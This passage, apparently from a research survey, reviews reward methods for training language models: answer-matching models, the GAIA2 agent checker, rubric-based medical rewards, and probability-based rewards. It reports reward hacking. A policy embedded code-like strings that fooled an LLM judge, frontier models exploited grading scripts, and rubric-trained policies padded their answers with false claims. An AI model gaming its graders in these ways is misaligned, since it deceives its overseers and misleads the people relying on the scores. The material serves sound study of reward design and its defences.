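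The ExamQA questions were multiple-choice. Su and colleagues removed the wrong options and kept the correct one as the reference answer, so the policy had to write its own answer. This is an easy way to get expert answers, but some questions, such as one asking which of several drugs treats a condition, may have other right answers once the options are gone.

Only 60.3% of the maths problems and 45.4% of the multi-subject questions had a single numerical answer that a rule could check. In the maths test set, reference answers averaged 34 to 54 words, depending on the school level, compared with about one word in GSM8K and MATH. Some reference answers included an explanation or covered several sub-questions.

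Su and colleagues therefore trained an answer-matching model, in four steps:

1. They took 20,000 questions from each collection and trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on them, sampling four responses per question.
2. A 72-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared the last line of each response with the reference answer and gave a verdict of 1 or 0, which also served as the policy's reward.
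3. They saved all 160,000 responses with their verdicts.
4. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to predict the verdicts.

The responses came from a policy that was changing as it trained, so the data included formatting faults and answers of varying quality. The researchers expected this variation to make the small model more robust. No person labelled anything at this stage.

They then trained new policies on 30,000 other questions from each collection. The table shows the percentage of test answers marked correct after training with one of the three reinforcement-learning algorithms they tried and rewards of 1 or 0.

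| Source of the reward | School maths | College subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 43.4 | 15.0 |
| Rule | 58.5 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.6 | 28.4 |
| Trained 7-billion-parameter model | 63.0 | 28.1 |

Rewards from the small model were as useful as those from the large model that had taught it. The small model's advantage over the rule grew with more training data. With 100,000 questions, the policy trained on the small model's verdicts reached 65.0% in maths and 35.0% in the college subjects, while the policy trained with the rule fell to 51.7% and 16.9%.

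The rule was a weak baseline, though. It accepted a response if it contained the reference answer word for word, which is much cruder than Math-Verify and nearly useless for a 50-word reference. It may also have been exploitable, since a response that lists many possible answers is more likely to contain the right one. Su and colleagues did not investigate why the policies trained with the rule got worse.

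Another weakness of the scores is that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both marked the test answers and supplied the verdicts used to train the small model. A policy that learned to exploit quirks in Qwen's marking would therefore score well even if its answers had not improved. The researchers compared Qwen's marking with GPT-4o's and found strong agreement, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.86 in maths and 0.88 in the other subjects (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But two language models can make the same mistake, and the comparison did not include human markers.

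They also tried a graded reward based on the model's confidence. If the model answers 1 with a probability of 0.8, the reward is 0.8, and if it answers 0 with the same probability, the reward is 0.2. With one algorithm, this raised the college-subject score from 27.3% to 31.2%. With another, it made almost no difference (29.1% and 29.0%).

The method can match a wider range of answers, but it still needs a reference answer for every question. Su and colleagues point out that judging a response without one is much harder, because the judge has to find the first mistake itself. Their 7-billion-parameter model never learned to do that, so it would be of no use on a law question that no examiner has answered.

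### Agents that send messages and book cabs

An agent's work often leaves a record that a program can inspect. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,120 tasks in a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a cab service. One task is to add one year to the listed age of every contact aged 24 or younger. Another is to message the colleagues the user is meeting that day to ask who is ordering the cab, and to order one if nobody replies within three minutes.

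For each task, people wrote the shortest sequence of actions that would complete it. Only actions that change something count, such as sending a message or editing a contact. The agent may search and read freely, since there are many good ways to find information.

The checker first confirms that the agent used the same tools the same number of times as the known sequence. It then tries to match each action in the sequence with one of the agent's:

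- Fields such as the identity of a contact or an email must match exactly.
- A language model decides whether free text, such as the body of a message, is equivalent.
- An action must come after the actions it depends on, but independent actions can come in any order.
- Where timing matters, the action must fall between 5 seconds before and 25 seconds after the expected moment, so the agent in the example has to order the cab between 2 minutes 55 seconds and 3 minutes 25 seconds after sending its messages.

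On 450 runs that people had labelled, the checker had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.95. A language model judging the same runs without the exact comparisons had a precision of 0.53, so nearly half the runs it accepted were failures.

These figures depend on tasks with one acceptable outcome. The checker rejects an agent that sends the right message through a different messaging app from the one in the known sequence. It also rejects an agent that puts an event in the wrong place and then corrects it, even though the calendar ends up right. Froger and colleagues consider rejecting corrected mistakes useful for safety. They deal with the messaging app problem by having the task's author state the user's preferences precisely, which real users seldom do.

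When Froger and colleagues used the checker as a reward, a policy learned to exploit it on search tasks. In these tasks, the only action that counts is the message giving the user the answer, so the verdict depended largely on the language model. The policy began to put code-like strings in its messages, and these strings became more complicated as training went on. They caused the language model to accept wrong answers. The researchers added another language-model check, which looks at the style of the message and is the same for every task. In follow-up training runs, this stopped the exploit and prevented others from appearing.

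As with the hybrid maths checker, the language model failed but the rules did not. However, scripts that grade agents can also have loopholes. In an audit of 13 frontier models, Gupta and Joshi report that the models exploited such graders in between 0% and 22.3% of cases. Tightening the graders cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the success rate on the tasks.

### Rubrics for medical and scientific advice

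A question such as "My father has started this medicine and feels dizzy, what should we do?" has no reference answer. Developers can instead write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for that particular question. A language model decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is

R = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all the criteria)

If a rubric's criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and a response meets the first and last, it earns 7/10 = 0.7. The judge that decides whether a response meets each criterion can make mistakes, and the rubric itself can also be wrong.

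*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the two problems separately. The Scale AI team trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Their reference panel consisted of three frontier models from different companies, none of which was used in training.

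Every 25 training steps, the researchers examined the criteria that the training judge marked as met but had not at the previous check. They counted a new mark as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it, so their error figures are more likely to be too low than too high.

| Judge | Domain | Agreement with the panel before training | Wrong share of new credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
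| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92.1% | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of medical training with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the policy's apparent improvement was false. This share may have risen partly through chance rather than exploitation, because random changes in an unreliable judge's verdicts make up more of the new credits once real improvement slows. But chance alone would not explain why the training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still improving at the end of training.

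The judges made three main kinds of mistake, in roughly equal numbers. They accepted responses that met only part of a criterion, such as one that gave a diagnosis but not the reason for it when the criterion required both. They also gave credit for points a response had only implied, and accepted related points in place of the required ones. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of the three kinds were nearly the same.

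The researchers also found a way to detect problems in training without a panel. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled responses, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write those responses without the rubric. This gap shrinks while the policy is genuinely learning. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. The training reward showed no sign of the problem.

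### Why a better judge does not repair a bad rubric

Even training with the strong judge produced a policy that did worse than the untrained model when a panel of three models compared their medical responses without the rubric. The panel preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4% of questions in that comparison, although it preferred the trained policy's on 85.8% when it used the rubric.

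In their ratings on a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its overall quality rating fell by 1.02.

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that a response meets by including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Less than 9% was on criteria that require a statement to be true or something to be absent. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first group and fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for the second. Responses also became longer and contained more false claims.

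Suppose a rubric asks for four possible causes of dizziness. A policy can list twelve, three of them wrong, and still meet the criterion in full. Even a perfect judge would have to award the credit, because the rubric doesn't cover wrong causes. A better judge only applies the rubric more faithfully, so it can't correct for what the rubric leaves out. However, the overall decline in quality in medicine was about half as large with the better judge as with the weak one, and it was smaller still in science.

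Writing criteria against every fault is harder than listing what an answer should include, because an answer can go wrong in far more ways. The researchers suggest giving more weight to faults or updating the rubrics during training, but they did not test either. Their explanation rests on correlations, and they trained each policy only once. The panel's ratings also come from language models, though its verdicts on individual criteria agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

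### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

Two methods, VeriFree and RLPR, dispense with the step of comparing answers. Gupta and Joshi describe both. In VeriFree, the policy writes its reasoning z for a problem x, and the reward is the probability that it would then give the reference answer a*:

r = πθ(a* | x, z)

If the policy's reasoning about Beth's cookies leaves it 70% likely to answer 6, the reward is 0.7. With exact matching, the policy would have to produce an answer, and the reward would be 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest. When there is only one correct answer, the two methods give the same reward on average, but the probability varies less from sample to sample.

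Rewards that credit only the exact form of the reference answer differ from those of a good answer-matching model when an answer can take several forms. Suppose the reference is "1/2" and the policy would write "1/2" half the time, "0.5" 40% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. The policy is right 90% of the time, but its reward is only 0.5 because "0.5" does not match the reference. Gupta and Joshi interpret this as exchanging a model's false positives for the false negatives of exact matching. Adding equivalent forms of the reference answer helped only slightly.

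Multiplying token probabilities also penalises long answers. If each of 30 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the product is about 0.04. RLPR uses the average instead, which is 0.9. On general questions that people had labelled, RLPR's reward ranked a correct response above an incorrect one about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for an answer-matching model and 61% for a rule. However, RLPR still gives correct paraphrases too little reward.

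Neither VeriFree nor RLPR has a separate judge that the policy could fool. But both need a reference answer to calculate a probability, so they can't be used on a wider range of questions than the exam questions of Su and colleagues. They also don't check the reasoning, so a faulty argument earns a high reward if it makes the right answer likely.

### When "verifiable" means matching a stored preference

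Some judges for essays and conversation are also said to learn from verifiable rewards, though the reward may check only the judge's verdict and not the work being judged. In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to compare two responses, write an analysis and name the better one. They defined the reward as 1 if the verdict matches a stored label and 0 otherwise. In practice, they sampled eight judgements for each example, kept those whose verdict matched the label, and gave the verdict extra weight in training.

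Heimdall received its reward in the same way, but all its labels came from a final-answer checker, while CompassJudger-2's came from several sources. Some were for questions from GSM8K and other benchmarks with reference answers, and these labels record whether a response was correct. Others came from public collections of preferences between responses. A third group came from a language model that chose between two responses according to a stated style.

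If a stored label marks the longer of two condolence letters as better, a judge that picks the shorter one scores 0. The program has checked only whether the judge agrees with the label, not which letter is better. Training on such labels can be worthwhile, but the judge learns any bias in the preferences, and a policy can then exploit it.

The same distinction applies to test scores. The 7-billion-parameter CompassJudger-2 scored 63.1 on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can recognise correct answers to knowledge and programming questions. It scored 60.5 on the researchers' own benchmark, which treats the majority verdict of three language models as the truth, so that score mainly measures agreement with those models.

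### How much work could a program check?

No one appears to have published an estimate of the share of real work that a program could check. The closest work is *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), which rates how feasible it would be to train a model by reinforcement learning on each of 17,893 tasks in O*NET, a US database of what people do in their jobs. It scores 43.9% of the tasks zero because they fail a test of physical feasibility. The other 10,045 tasks average 52.0, with wide variation.

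The index combines eight ratings, and a task could score well on most of them without having a reliable automatic check, so the index doesn't estimate checkability. A score of 52 also doesn't mean that a program can check 52% of the task. The study does suggest that most occupations are mixed, since only 47 score zero throughout.

People who expect automatic checks to cover more fields can point to the amount of existing material. Su and colleagues collected more than 1.4 million answers that examiners had already written, and a 7-billion-parameter model was enough to check whether responses matched them. Froger and colleagues say their software could be extended to customer support and desktop work by defining the tools for each setting. People using their annotation interface wrote smartphone tasks about five times as fast as by hand. Froger and colleagues expect that models trained on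 such checks will eventually solve their benchmark.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes the opposing case on economic grounds. It argues that a task can be automated only if it is cheap both to produce the output and to have a person verify it. More computing power lowers the cost of production, but verification depends on human time and slowly accumulated experience, so it becomes the limit.

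An automatic check gets round that limit only if one human-written criterion can be used to mark many outputs. This works well for an arithmetic problem but less well for medical advice, where each patient's question needs its own rubric and the answer may be used only once.

Language models can also write the criteria, but quality apparently suffers somewhat. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which policies trained on rubrics written without a reference answer scored 32.0 on HealthBench, against 35.9 for those trained on rubrics written with one. The optimists' case is therefore strongest where experts have already recorded answers or where a task leaves a definite result. Neither side has shown that an easily checked criterion can capture good advice or good writing.

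A verifier trained on checkable problems might be able to judge other problems without any new criteria, if what it learns carries over. ThinkPRM, trained on maths, also judged graduate-level physics better than its rival, but those questions have definite answers. CompassJudger-2 handles open-ended conversation, but its training data included preferences, so its results can't show whether training on checked outcomes alone would have been enough.
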